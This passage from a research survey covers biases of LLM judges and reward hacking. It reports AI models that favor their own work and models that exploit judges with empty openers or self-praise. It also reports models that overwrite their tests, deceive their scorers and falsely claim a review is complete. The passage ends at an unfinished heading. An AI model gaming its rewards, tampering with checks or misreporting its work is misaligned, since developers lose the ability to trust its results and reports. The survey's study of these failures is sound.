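Chen, Wang and colleagues turned this comparison into the *DBG score*, the difference between the biased judge and a "gold" judge. Let δ be how much better the judge's own answer is than its rival's, and b the extra credit that the judge gives itself. They model the chance that the judge picks its own answer as σ(δ + b), where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability and equals 50% at zero. An unbiased judge would pick that answer with probability σ(δ), so

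DBG = average of [σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)].

If the two answers are equally good and b is 0.5, the judge picks its own 62.2% of the time instead of 50%, for a DBG score of 12.2 points. If its own answer is much better (δ = 2), the same b raises that rate only from 88.1% to 92.4%, for a score of 4.3 points. DBG scores are therefore comparable only between pairs of models with similar gaps in quality.

In the experiments, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 supplied the gold judgments by majority vote. The judge compared each pair of answers in both orders, because many models favor an answer based on its position. Self-preference seemed weaker in larger models. When Qwen2.5 models of different sizes judged their own answers against those of Llama-3.1-70B, the 0.5-billion-parameter model had a DBG score of 41.7 points and the 14-billion-parameter model had 2.1.

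The DBG score of 41.7 may have little to do with favoritism, though. A judge that chose at random would pick its own answers half the time. If the gold panel preferred the tiny model's answers only 8% of the time, guessing alone would give the model a score of 42.

The gold judgments are also imperfect. On 100 pairs of answers, the panel and human annotators gave the stronger model similar win rates (66% and 63%), but they disagreed on 26 of the pairs. This makes a DBG score of two or three points hard to interpret.

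### Separating a lenient judge from a biased one

For judges that give scores instead of choosing a winner, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, separate severity from self-bias with a regression. In simplified form, it is

judge's score = a + β × human score + γ × own + error,

where "own" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer and 0 otherwise. The constant a captures the judge's general severity, β measures how closely its scores follow human ratings, and γ is its self-bias. The full version adds a term for answers by the judge's relatives, meaning other models from the same family.

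In their illustration, a is 0, β is 0.8 and γ is 0.25. If people rate two answers at 0.5, the judge gives its own 0.65 and the other 0.40. If people rate the judge's own answer at only 0.2, the judge gives it 0.41, almost the same as the better answer's 0.40. Anyone who looked only at the judge's scores would then see no bias.

The slope β also accounts for score compression, which made GPT-OSS 120B look self-favoring under the double subtraction in *K-Bench*. A judge that compresses its scores has a low β, so the regression attributes its generous score for its own weak work to β rather than γ.

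Spiliopoulou and colleagues had nine models answer 596 prompts, and three trained raters scored every answer for qualities such as helpfulness and faithfulness to a source text. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers, while two older Claude models showed almost no self-bias. Llama 3 8B underrated its own answers, mostly on faithfulness. The GPT and Claude judges also favored other models from their own families. These biases were small, around 0.02 on a scale with a maximum of 1, but most of the average scores fell between 0.90 and 1, so they could change a ranking.

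The weak point is that γ absorbs any real quality the raters missed. If Claude's answers were better in a way that Claude noticed and people didn't, the regression would count this as bias. The pattern still held when Spiliopoulou and colleagues replaced the human ratings with the average scores of unrelated language models.

### Counting mistakes in the judge's favor

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used math, general knowledge and programming tasks, whose answers can be checked without anyone's ratings. They had 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven others, and looked at cases where exactly one of the two answers was right. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own solution to a math problem, that solution was right 96.6% of the time. But when its own solution was wrong, it still chose it 86% of the time. Both figures can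 be true because Qwen2.5-72B was seldom wrong when the other model was right.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, adapted the 86% measure to rubric grading, in which a judge decides separately whether an output meets each item on a list, such as "no commas". Let O(J, M) be the share of model M's failed items that judge J wrongly marks as passed. The self-preference ratio is

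O(J, J) ÷ the average of O(J, M) over models outside J's family.

A judge that passes 15% of its own failures and 10% of other models' failures has a ratio of 1.5, while a ratio of 1 means the judge is equally lenient with all models, including itself.

Pombal and colleagues tested 12 judges. On IFEval, where a program can check whether an output followed each instruction, 11 of the judges' ratios were above 1, but most were too close to 1 to rule out chance. Some ratios were far larger on LiveCodeBench, where the judge has to decide which hidden tests a piece of code would pass. GPT-5 had a ratio of 20.2, GPT-OSS 120B had 6.0, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 1.8 and Qwen3 235B had 0.8.

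A ratio of 20 could mean 20% against 1% or 2% against 0.1%. GPT-5 was right in 97% of its verdicts on this benchmark. It also programs well, so the bugs in its failed programs may be unusually hard to spot. Pombal and colleagues therefore compared only programs that the 12 judges as a group had found about equally hard to grade. In the hardest group, GPT-5's ratio was still 13.7, while GPT-OSS 120B's fell to 1.1.

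Two other results in the paper suggest that GPT-5's ratio of 20.2 probably reflects both favoritism and subtle bugs that other judges also miss. The ratio for GPT-5's programs was still 4.2 when GPT-5 voted alongside four judges from other families. GPT-OSS 120B, which comes from the same company, was more lenient with GPT-5's failures than with its own (9.0 against 6.0).

### When the judge is simply bad at the question

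A model that got a question wrong is likely to misjudge other answers to it too, whoever wrote them. To separate this effect from self-preference, *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) measures the probability that a judge prefers its own wrong or inferior answer to a better one, then replaces the judge's answer with another model's wrong or inferior answer to the same question and measures again. If the probability is 60% for the judge's own answer and 55% for the other model's, only 5 percentage points can come from self-preference.

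They applied this control to four earlier sets of experiments, covering 37,448 comparisons. Only 10.4% of the self-preference that the older methods measured was left, and 44% of the results showed no bias or a negative one. The excess varied widely:

| Judge | Task | Chance it gave its own inferior answer | Excess over another model's inferior answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Math | 54.1% | +20.0 points |
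| Qwen2.5-14B | Math | 35.7% | −2.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | General knowledge | 65.4% | +23.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | General knowledge | 18.7% | −12.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Everyday requests | 43.5% | +22.9 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 |

Larger models tended to keep more of their measured bias, though some of these figures are based on few cases. For example, Qwen2.5-72B got only 20 of the math comparisons wrong.

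The control is imperfect because two wrong answers are not always equally tempting. Roytburg and colleagues reran the analysis using only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, and the results were consistent but noisier. Their finding changes the explanation for most of the errors but doesn't make them harmless. If a developer uses Qwen2.5-72B to check its own math, the model will still pick its own answer about half the time when that answer is wrong.

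### Judges that underrate themselves

Other models besides Llama 3 8B also favor their own answers. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared only answers of about equal quality. A GPT-5 model and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers of 20 other models to 100 requests, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25 on a 10-point scale. Each of the 20 models then judged such pairs in both orders. A model's bias is the share of pairs in which it chose its own answer both times, minus the rate at which it chose a given model's answer both times when neither answer was its own.

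LongCat-Flash-Chat scored 74.1% − 43.4%, or about 31 points in its own favor. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 19.3% − 42.2%, or about 23 points against itself. In total, eight models favored themselves, nine underrated themselves and three were close to zero. A score of zero can reflect inconsistency rather than fairness. Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.7% − 0.7% because its choice almost always changed when the answers swapped places.

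The method uses GPT-5 and Gemini to judge which answers are equal in quality. If both overrated Claude's answers, Claude would seem to underrate itself even if its own ratings were accurate. Three human experts sorted cases chosen to be close by quality, and their groupings matched the automatic ones for 79.8% of the pairs, so some of the "equal" pairs were probably unequal.

The same model can also favor itself on one test and not on another. In Pombal and colleagues' study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was lenient with its own programs (1.78) but close to neutral on instructions (0.98) and medical conversations (0.93). GPT-4o overrated itself in Spiliopoulou and colleagues' regression, but Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *UDA*, found that it rated itself 38% lower than other judges did on a set of hard requests. A smaller model, GLM-4-Flash, rated itself 90% higher on the same set. Spiliopoulou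 and colleagues used human ratings as their reference, while *UDA* used rival models, which may account for some of the disagreement. A developer therefore can't assume that a model's self-preference on one test will hold on others.

### Proposed causes

The oldest explanation for self-preference is self-recognition. In 2024 Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng reported that GPT-4 could recognize its own text, and that models that were better at this favored their own text more. When Roytburg and colleagues later repeated the summarization experiments with their control, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 no longer favored themselves. But Pombal and colleagues found evidence of a link when they asked nine judges whether they had written each output. On programming, the self-preference ratio was 1.88 for the judges' own outputs that they recognized and 0.72 for those they didn't. This difference could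 also arise if judges are more inclined to claim programs they think are correct.

A second team, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, proposed in 2024 that judges favor familiar text. They measured familiarity by *perplexity*, which is low when a model can easily predict each next word of a text. A model's own writing usually has low perplexity for that model. If familiarity fully explained self-preference, a judge would treat its own outputs and equally familiar outputs by others alike. Pombal and colleagues compared outputs in the most familiar quarter and still found a ratio of 1.48 on programming. The ratio was only 1.03 on medical conversations, but most of those nine judges had shown little self-preference there to begin with.

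Language model judges' preference for their own work seems to depend somewhat on style. Chen, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in the same "attractive" style, and Llama-3.1-8B's DBG score fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. A humorous rewrite lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score from 8.4 to 5.9. But the experiment didn't control for bad judging. Rewriting could also bring a weak model's answers closer in quality to its rival's, which would lower the DBG score of a judge that was partly guessing.

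Training two models on the same data can weaken each one's preference for its own answers over the other's. When Chen, Wang and colleagues trained a Llama and a Qwen model on the same conversations, the models' DBG self-preference scores against each other fell from 10.5 to 2.1 and from 2.1 to 1.1. However, the same similarity could make a judge favor similarly trained models over unrelated ones. Li and colleagues reported in 2025 that judges also favor models trained on text that the judges generated.

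Output length by itself explains little of the judges' self-bias. When Spiliopoulou and colleagues added length to their regression, their estimates of self-bias hardly changed. Pombal and colleagues did find more self-preference for longer outputs on two of their three benchmarks, perhaps because long outputs are harder to check.

Of the proposed explanations, self-recognition has held up best under the 2026 controls, at least as a correlation. Familiarity does not fully explain the bias, and nobody has yet retested the style and shared-data results against Roytburg and colleagues' baseline.

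### The same action, judged as one's own

All these studies compare different outputs, so differences in quality can always affect the results. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) kept the output fixed and changed only where it appeared in the conversation. In the baseline, a user presents an action in a new conversation and asks the model to rate it. In the other conditions, the action appears in the model's own turn, and the model rates it either in the same reply or when the user asks in the next message. They call it *self-attribution bias* when the model rates the action as safer or more correct in these conditions than in the baseline.

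One study tested ten models on tasks such as fixing bugs in real software. When GPT-5 rated its own code in a new conversation, it rated a fix that passed the software's tests above one that failed in about 99% of pairs, with ties counting as half. This fell to 92% when it rated the code in the message after writing it, and to 89% when it rated it in the same reply. The bias mostly raised ratings for failed fixes and barely changed those for working ones.

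Some shifts were much larger. In one setting, comments planted in the source code had led a model to write an insecure change. The model was five times as likely to approve that change when it appeared as its own earlier work. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 leaked confidential documents by email. It sometimes rated the leak's risk 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action.

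The code's position in the conversation was not enough by itself to cause the bias. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's code as though it were its own earlier work, its ratings separated good fixes from bad ones 99% of the time. In the coding tasks, the bias was strongest when the model had written the code itself, which suggests that something in the content also affects the ratings. A self-monitoring model may therefore look reliable when developers test it on stored actions from other models, but judge its own actions too leniently.

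The experiments were short and simple, and Khullar and colleagues did not study long agent sessions. They also found that telling a model it had written a piece of code, without placing the code in the model's own turn, typically changed its risk rating by less than half a point out of ten.

### Labels without any writing

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested such labels with material that no model had written. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200 sentences describing events, characters, settings and styles. All ten models then scored the 300 selections from 1 to 7 for qualities such as originality and coherence. Word choice could not reveal which model had made a selection, but a simple program could still identify the model 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance.

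Without labels, Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points above the others, and Qwen3.6-35B scored its own 0.90 points below. But most judges agreed that Kimi's selections were good. After adjusting for the quality of the selections and the severity of the judges, Chae and colleagues found an average self-preference of 0.18 points, which fell to 0.003 when they left out two judges that gave nearly every selection the same scores. This is also evidence against the idea that judges favor whatever is familiar, because such judges should have favored selections that matched their own habits.

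The researchers then matched selections that a judge had scored about equally and labeled each one as "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Selections labeled as the judge's own scored 0.43 points higher on average, whether or not the label was true. The real author made a difference of only 0.02 points. All ten judges gave higher scores under the self-label, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro raised its scores for work labeled as its own, while GPT-5.5 lowered its scores for work labeled as another model's.

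In a follow-up on research proposals, the self-label raised overall scores by about 0.2 points on a 10-point scale but lowered feasibility scores by about 0.1.

Khullar and colleagues found that stated authorship had very little effect. The two results are closer than they appear, since 0.43 points is about 7% of the range from 1 to 7, and half a point is 5% of the range from 0 to 10. Taste in stories may also be easier to sway than a judgment about whether code is insecure.

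### Why this bias needs no reward

In all these experiments, the judges' settings stayed fixed and the judges received no reward for their verdicts, unlike a model that trains on its own grades. Reversing a judge's reward to see whether its verdict changes would therefore miss self-preference, because the judge favors its own work whatever the reward. A better test keeps the reward the same and changes the apparent author, as Khullar and Chae and their colleagues did.

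Earlier training may still have produced the bias. Chen, Wang and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B had a DBG score of 25.6 points before the training that turns it into an assistant, and 0.2 points afterward. This suggests the bias can arise before any training on human preferences, although some of the 25.6 points may reflect guessing. If someone later used a biased judge's verdicts as a reward, training would also have more inflated grades to reinforce.

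### Hiding authorship and other remedies

The simplest remedy is to remove the signs of authorship. Khullar and colleagues recommend copying the action into a new conversation before asking for a verdict, which largely avoids the effect of where the action appears. This takes more computation than a follow-up question, which can reuse computation from the original conversation. It also can't hide clues in the work itself. Mahbub and Feng tried to remove those clues by replacing words with synonyms and paraphrasing answers to a reading test. But when Roytburg and colleagues applied their control to that test, two of the three judges showed no remaining self-preference for such changes to remove.

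Another option is to let several models vote. On LiveCodeBench, a panel of five cut the ratio for GPT-5's programs from 20.2 to 4.2 and for Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 1.8 to 1.3, but on IFEval the reductions were too small to distinguish from chance. Pombal and colleagues found that the accuracy of a panel's members mattered more than how many model families they came from. *UDA* trains a small network to adjust the judges' ratings toward their consensus. On its own test set, the gap between a model's rating of itself and the other judges' rating of it ranged from −21% to +56% before the adjustment and from −15% to +4% after it. The average correlation with human rankings rose from 0.65 to 0.81. But the method pulls a good judge toward a mistaken majority, and it would preserve any bias that most judges share.

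A developer can also reserve one model family for judging and keep it out of the competition. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) recommends this but warns that the bias may persist, because different families learn from much of the same text. If human ratings are available, Spiliopoulou and colleagues suggest estimating γ and subtracting it from the judge's scores for its own work. That correction should hold only for similar tasks, because self-preference varies so much.

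Yang and colleagues had judges compare two answers and pick a winner separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The answer that won most of the five won overall. This reduced judges' bias toward their own answers by 31.5% on average compared with scoring each answer separately. The result seems to conflict with Pombal and colleagues' finding that judges favor themselves more when they compare two answers directly than when they grade one at a time. Splitting the decision into five parts may reduce the bias more than direct comparison increases it, but neither study tested this.

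The evidence that longer reasoning reduces self-preference is mixed. Chen, Wei and colleagues reported that it made judges less likely to defend their own wrong answers. With Roytburg and colleagues' control, the benefit was inconsistent, and Qwen models often favored themselves more after reasoning step by step. When Pombal and colleagues raised Claude Sonnet 4.5 from its default setting to high reasoning effort on IFEval, its accuracy as a judge rose from 84% to 92%, but its self-preference ratio also rose, from 0.98 to 1.63.

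## When training exploits a separate judge

Suppose a developer avoids self-preference by having an unrelated model judge the solver's answers. The solver gets 5% of its answers right, and the judge accepts every right answer and 10% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it accepts all 50 right ones and 95 of the 950 wrong ones. About 66% of the accepted answers are therefore wrong, and training on acceptance reinforces them along with the right ones.

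The share of accepted answers that are right is the judge's *precision*, here about 34%. It depends on the solver as well as the judge. If the solver were right half the time, the same judge would have a precision of about 91%. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model learned to write programs from the verdicts of either a small judge or a larger one. The small judge recognized slightly more of the correct programs but had lower precision. *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty judges by Gupta and Joshi (2026), reports that the model's best score was 0.704 with the small judge and 0.871 with the larger one. There was only one run per judge, so the comparison cannot show that precision made the difference. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) isolates the effect better by keeping the training method fixed and changing only the filter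 that selects programs for the model to learn from. It identifies precision as the cause of the different results.

Low precision doesn't always ruin training, though. Suppose the judge's mistakes are random and the solver learns to reproduce the accepted answers exactly. The solver then starts the second round with 34% of its answers right. Each round with the same judge multiplies the ratio of right to wrong answers by ten, so the share of right answers rises to 84% in the next round and 98% in the one after.

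Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work this out for reinforcement learning. Let J be the share of right answers that the judge accepts minus the share of wrong answers that it accepts, which is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 in the example. If p is the probability of a wrong answer, η the step size and σ the spread of the rewards, then p changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)².

When J is positive, training eventually eliminates wrong answers, and the judge's mistakes only slow this down. When J is negative, wrong answers eventually replace right ones. Rad and colleagues saw the same boundary at J = 0 when they flipped rewards at random while training a model to write Python. In a run of fixed length, slower learning still means a worse final result. For the Python experiment, Gupta and Joshi cite final scores of about 15 or 16 at J = 0.3, compared with 20.8 for accurate rewards.

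### Mistakes that the actor can learn to cause

Now suppose that the 95 wrong answers all open with the same phrase, and that the judge accepts anything that opens with it. J is still 0.9 at the start. But once the solver uses the phrase every time, the judge accepts all its wrong answers and J falls to 0, even though the judge hasn't changed. In Rad and colleagues' model, when several kinds of answer earn the same reward, the solver ends up giving the kind that was most common at the start. Here that is answers with the phrase, which start at 9.5%, compared with 5% for right answers.

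Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this by putting faults into an otherwise perfect judge. Two small models practiced adding and subtracting decimals, and in some runs the judge accepted any output that contained a certain word. Gupta and Joshi report that a model's accuracy reached 85.6% with an accurate judge, leveled off at 64.3% when the word was "Certainly", and fell to 0.6% when it was "python". With "Certainly", the model opened its answers with the word but mostly still did the arithmetic properly. With "python", accuracy fell because the model began writing something that looked like a program, followed by a made-up result.

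The two faults have the same design, but this model tends to use one word in polite explanations and the other in code. The damage depended on how often the model used the word at first and how much extra reward it then got for using it. A fault that worked only half the time added too little reward for the model to exploit it.

The number of mistakes a judge made did not reliably predict the outcome. A judge that accepted wrong answers on only one side of the right answer could cause a collapse, while a judge that accepted them on both sides made more mistakes but caused only a plateau. Rejecting right answers usually did less harm. When the judge rejected correct answers in English, a model learned to answer in Chinese. Egashira and colleagues also tried bringing in a perfect judge at intervals. Gupta and Joshi report that one perfect verdict every ten steps turned plateaus into delays,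 but preventing a collapse required one every two steps.

Real language model judges don't make their mistakes at random either. Zhou's panel shared many of its mistakes, and *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) finds shared mistakes among eight judges of high-school math. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the judges. The judges accepted about half of the wrong answers on average, so if their mistakes had been independent, at least six would have accepted the same wrong answer only about 15% of the time.

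Shared mistakes are not always exploitable. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studies models trained to write programs using a widely used set of tests known to miss some bugs. Nearly half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, but the share of wrong programs that passed did not grow in any of the three model families. The bugs were concentrated in particular tasks with weak tests, so a model could not learn a single trick, such as using a particular word, that worked across tasks.

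### How much optimization a reward model can take

Before these experiments, researchers had measured what happens when a model optimizes against a reward model, which has many small errors instead of one planted fault. For *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) needed a great many ratings, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its ratings, then optimized a language model against the smaller ones, using either *best-of-n sampling* (writing n answers and keeping the one with the highest score) or reinforcement learning.

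They measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence, which expresses how far the model's output probabilities have moved from where they started. With d as its square root, the gold score R followed

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

Here α reflects how quickly early optimization raises the gold score, and β how quickly the small reward model's errors reduce that gain. The gold score rises, peaks and then falls, while the small model's score keeps rising. With best-of-n sampling, the peak comes at d = α/(2β), and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, the peak comes at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain is gone at about 2.7 times that distance.

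If α is 1 and β is 0.2, for instance, best-of-n sampling reaches its highest gold score, 1.25, at about 1,400 answers. Sampling 60,000 answers lowers the score only to 1.16. The KL divergence grows slowly with the number of answers, n (it is log n − (n − 1)/n), so it takes a lot of sampling to lower the score much. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results up to n = 1,000 and checked it at 60,000, where it held.

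Gao and colleagues attribute most of this fall to answers unlike any the reward model was trained on. For example, longer answers might be better throughout its training data, so it keeps rewarding length after length has stopped helping. Random noise in the reward model would not produce such a fall. If its score were the gold score plus normally distributed noise of the same variance, each extra point of its score would bring half a point of real improvement, however far the optimization went.

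Larger reward models had a smaller β. More comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. A larger actor did not overoptimize more. A penalty for moving away from the original model, which developers often add as a safeguard, had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

Later work has mostly extended these curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods such as direct preference optimization, the one Zhou used. A quadratic in d fit about as well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact formula.

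Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They model responses as having independent, normally distributed quality with standard deviation σ, and prove that the average gain cannot exceed

σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the limit on KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes the logarithm, further optimization can't raise the ceiling, so a developer who wants to optimize further needs exponentially more data. If p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only 37%.

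In their experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model stood in for the human raters. For the smallest model trained on its judgments, the best achievable score closely followed the square root of log M (R² = 0.992), though log M fit almost as well (0.990). They tested best-of-n sampling and a calculation that approximates reinforcement learning, but did not train an actor. Like Gao and colleagues' gold model, theirs can't show what happens when the people who supply the ratings are mistaken.

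### A judge that rewarded empty answers

A curve that rises and then gradually falls gives a developer time to notice, but the training run described in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) went wrong much more abruptly. Zhao, Liu and colleagues were training a model to answer reasoning questions, with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. The judge had the correct answer to every question and only had to decide whether the model's response matched it. During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words). The model had stopped answering and was writing only an opening such as "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step", which the judge kept marking as correct. According to Gupta and Joshi, 94.26% of the outputs became "Thought Process:".

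Zhao and colleagues then gave 12 judges ten such responses, including a blank space and a colon, to questions from five datasets. The table shows how often some of these judges accepted the responses, and how accurate the same judges were on VerifyBench, a test made of ordinary responses.

| Judge | Accuracy on VerifyBench | Empty responses accepted, average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 92.5% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
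| Qwen2.5-72B | 94.3% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.1% | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95.0% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 95.7% | 6.0% | 37.3% |

Accuracy on ordinary responses is a poor predictor of this weakness. Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o are almost equally accurate, but one accepts empty responses more than four times as often as the other. These models are now old, and newer judges may do better on these ten responses. Accuracy could still fail to predict which judges accept other tricks, because a test made of ordinary responses doesn't contain the odd ones that training may discover.

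This may be partly because judges often reach the right verdict for bad reasons. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, had models pick the better of two responses and explain why, then compared the explanations with people's. In 20% to 30% of cases where a typical judge picked the right response, its explanation was flawed. A judge can often guess correctly because there are only two options. The figure may be somewhat high, since a sound criticism that no person made would count as a flaw.

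Having the judge reason first and then taking the majority of five verdicts lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 12.6% to 40.4%. Hiding the question from the judge, so that it saw only the response and the correct answer, worked far better in math, where Qwen2.5-72B's rate on grade-school problems fell from 87.6% to zero. Hiding the question is less useful when the judge needs the context to decide whether two answers mean the same thing.

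The main remedy was retraining. Zhao and colleagues cut 20,000 responses down to their first sentences and labeled these fragments as wrong. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B on the fragments and 160,000 ordinary examples. The new judge accepted 0.1% of the empty responses on average and 2.9% in the worst case, and its accuracy on VerifyBench was 94.5%. But most of the improvement came from the ordinary examples. An earlier judge, trained from the same model on those examples alone, already accepted only 1.1% on average. The fragments helped more with the worst case, which was 11.5% for the earlier judge.

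Gupta and Joshi point out that the retrained judge was tested only on a fixed list of responses, and no model trained against it. They also describe an experiment by Li, Wu and Liu that did include training. Against an ordinary judge, 5 of 10 runs on math problems collapsed, mostly into empty outputs. After the researchers retrained the judge on tricks they had found, the collapses stopped. But a new search found other tricks that fooled the retrained judges between 8.75% and 31% of the time, so retraining had removed the weaknesses that the model in training found, but not every weakness.

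### Self-praise and public tests

An actor can also exploit a judge with an answer that has real content. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) presents a language model that simulates computer environments by predicting what a terminal, website or phone would show after an agent's action. During training, an LLM judge rated each prediction from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as factual accuracy and consistency. The model began adding praise to its predictions, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", and repeating key terms from the judge's instructions. These additions raised its scores without improving the simulation.

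The Qwen team's first countermeasure was a program that praise cannot influence. For some of the data, it checks the prediction and gives either full marks or nothing. The team combined the judge's score and the program's score in a ratio of 9 to 1. If that ratio is a weighting, the program's check counts for fairly little. A prediction that failed it would lose 2.5 points out of 25, and praise that raised the judge's average rating by 0.56 would make up the loss. So the two other countermeasures probably matter as well. The judge's instructions require an exact match wherever the correct output is fully determined, so praise doesn't raise the score there. The team also removes the model's reasoning before the judge sees the prediction.

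Flattery is less likely to work on programs that run tests, but an actor can still fit its work to the tests it sees. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a study from the 2026 ICLR conference, examined agents that repeatedly revise a program to raise its score on public tests. The researchers also scored the programs on held-out tasks that the agents never saw. The public score improved but the held-out score did not in 73.8% of attempts to speed up code for graphics chips and 46.8% of attempts at algorithm problems. The share grew from 26.4% after 10 rounds of revision to 57.8% after 100.

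These agents search for better programs by trial and error, and the gap appears even though no one rewards the underlying model for its public scores. The percentages include any gain that fails to carry over, so they probably cover both deliberate shortcuts and ordinary overfitting, where a change suits the public tests by chance. Either way, the developer gets a program whose public score overstates its value. Prompting the agents to criticize their own work reduced the problem by 17 to 19 percentage points in some of the graphics-chip experiments. On the algorithm problems, it had no consistent effect and made the problem worse in some settings.

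### Exploiting a judge and tampering with it

All these actors exploited a judge's mistakes without changing the judge, which Everitt and Hutter call reward gaming rather than tampering. Gupta and Joshi's survey also includes two experiments on tampering, in which a model could overwrite the program that scored it. In one, Phi-4-mini ended up cheating in 99.9% of its attempts, and only 1.2% of its programs worked. Its early attempts at cheating failed, and it went back to the task for a while before it cheated successfully. This pattern was most likely when honest work earned little reward.

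In the other experiment, two of eight models learned to overwrite the tests through reinforcement learning alone. Six models were first trained on another model's solutions, 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of those six began cheating within 100 steps, and their real performance collapsed. A model can therefore learn to tamper from a small amount of training text, before it has received any reward for tampering.

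The two problems need different defenses. Preventing the actor from changing the scoring program doesn't stop the judge from accepting "Thought process:". A more accurate judge doesn't help if the actor can replace its verdict, or if the developers asked it the wrong question. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of medical answers in which a strong judge applied a list of criteria well throughout training. When other judges compared the trained and untrained models' answers without the list, they preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% of the prompts.

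Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might no longer hold once models could deliberately manipulate a reward model, which the models of 2022 were too weak to do. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that agents under evaluation in that incident put sustained effort into deceiving the program that scored them.

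## Agents that report their own work as complete

Most working agents decide for themselves when a job is finished, without a scoring program to check them, then write a short report assessing their own work for the person who requested it. The agent stops once it has declared success, and its report can lead that person to approve work that nobody has inspected. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that developers often hand over a task and come back to a report, which may be the only account they read before accepting the work. Another agent that resumes the job later may rely on the same report, because it has no memory of the earlier session.

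In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt describes setting up a program to stop an agent from quitting early. The program let the agent exit only after it had written a fixed statement that the task and its checklist were thoroughly complete. The agent sometimes wrote the statement when it was false.

### Five long but feasible reviews

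In September 2026, Smyth and colleagues published OverclaimBench, the set of tests behind the agent that opened 41 of 100 files and claimed to have read them all. It consists of five jobs, each of which ends in a one-page brief:

| Job | Files to review | Planted defects |
|---|---|---|
| Audit the security of a billing service | 100 | 4, including stored card numbers |
| Review a company's cloud infrastructure | 100 | 1, a fraud alarm with its response switched off |
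| Decide whether a payments service is ready for release | 221 | 4, including a missing authorization check |
| Check a collection of mathematical proofs | 240 | 3 incorrect steps |
| Plan a software team's next few weeks of work | 519 | 3, including a backup that reports success while failing |

Smyth and colleagues planted the defects and recorded beforehand which lines an agent would have to see to find each one. They didn't break any tools or withhold any files, and each collection was small enough for the commercial models to read in full. The prompt also asked the agent to explain how it had scoped its review.

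Twelve models each ran 20 times on every job, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three jobs involving code, which left 1,140 runs. The eight commercial models worked through their makers' command-line programs, as they would for a customer. The four open-weight models, which anyone can download, worked through Anthropic's Claude Code.

A program measured coverage from the results of the agent's tool calls. It counted a file as opened if even one line unique to that file reached the agent or a *subagent* (a helper the agent had started), including through a search or a bulk command. Among the runs that opened every file by this standard, 17.8% read less than half of the lines.

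If an agent left any file unopened, an LLM judge read its final report alongside the list of opened and unopened files and gave it one of three labels. An *admission* discloses that the review was incomplete, an *explicit overclaim* says that the agent read everything, and an *omission* does neither. Smyth and colleagues call a run misleading if it contains an explicit overclaim or an omission.

### What the agents told their users

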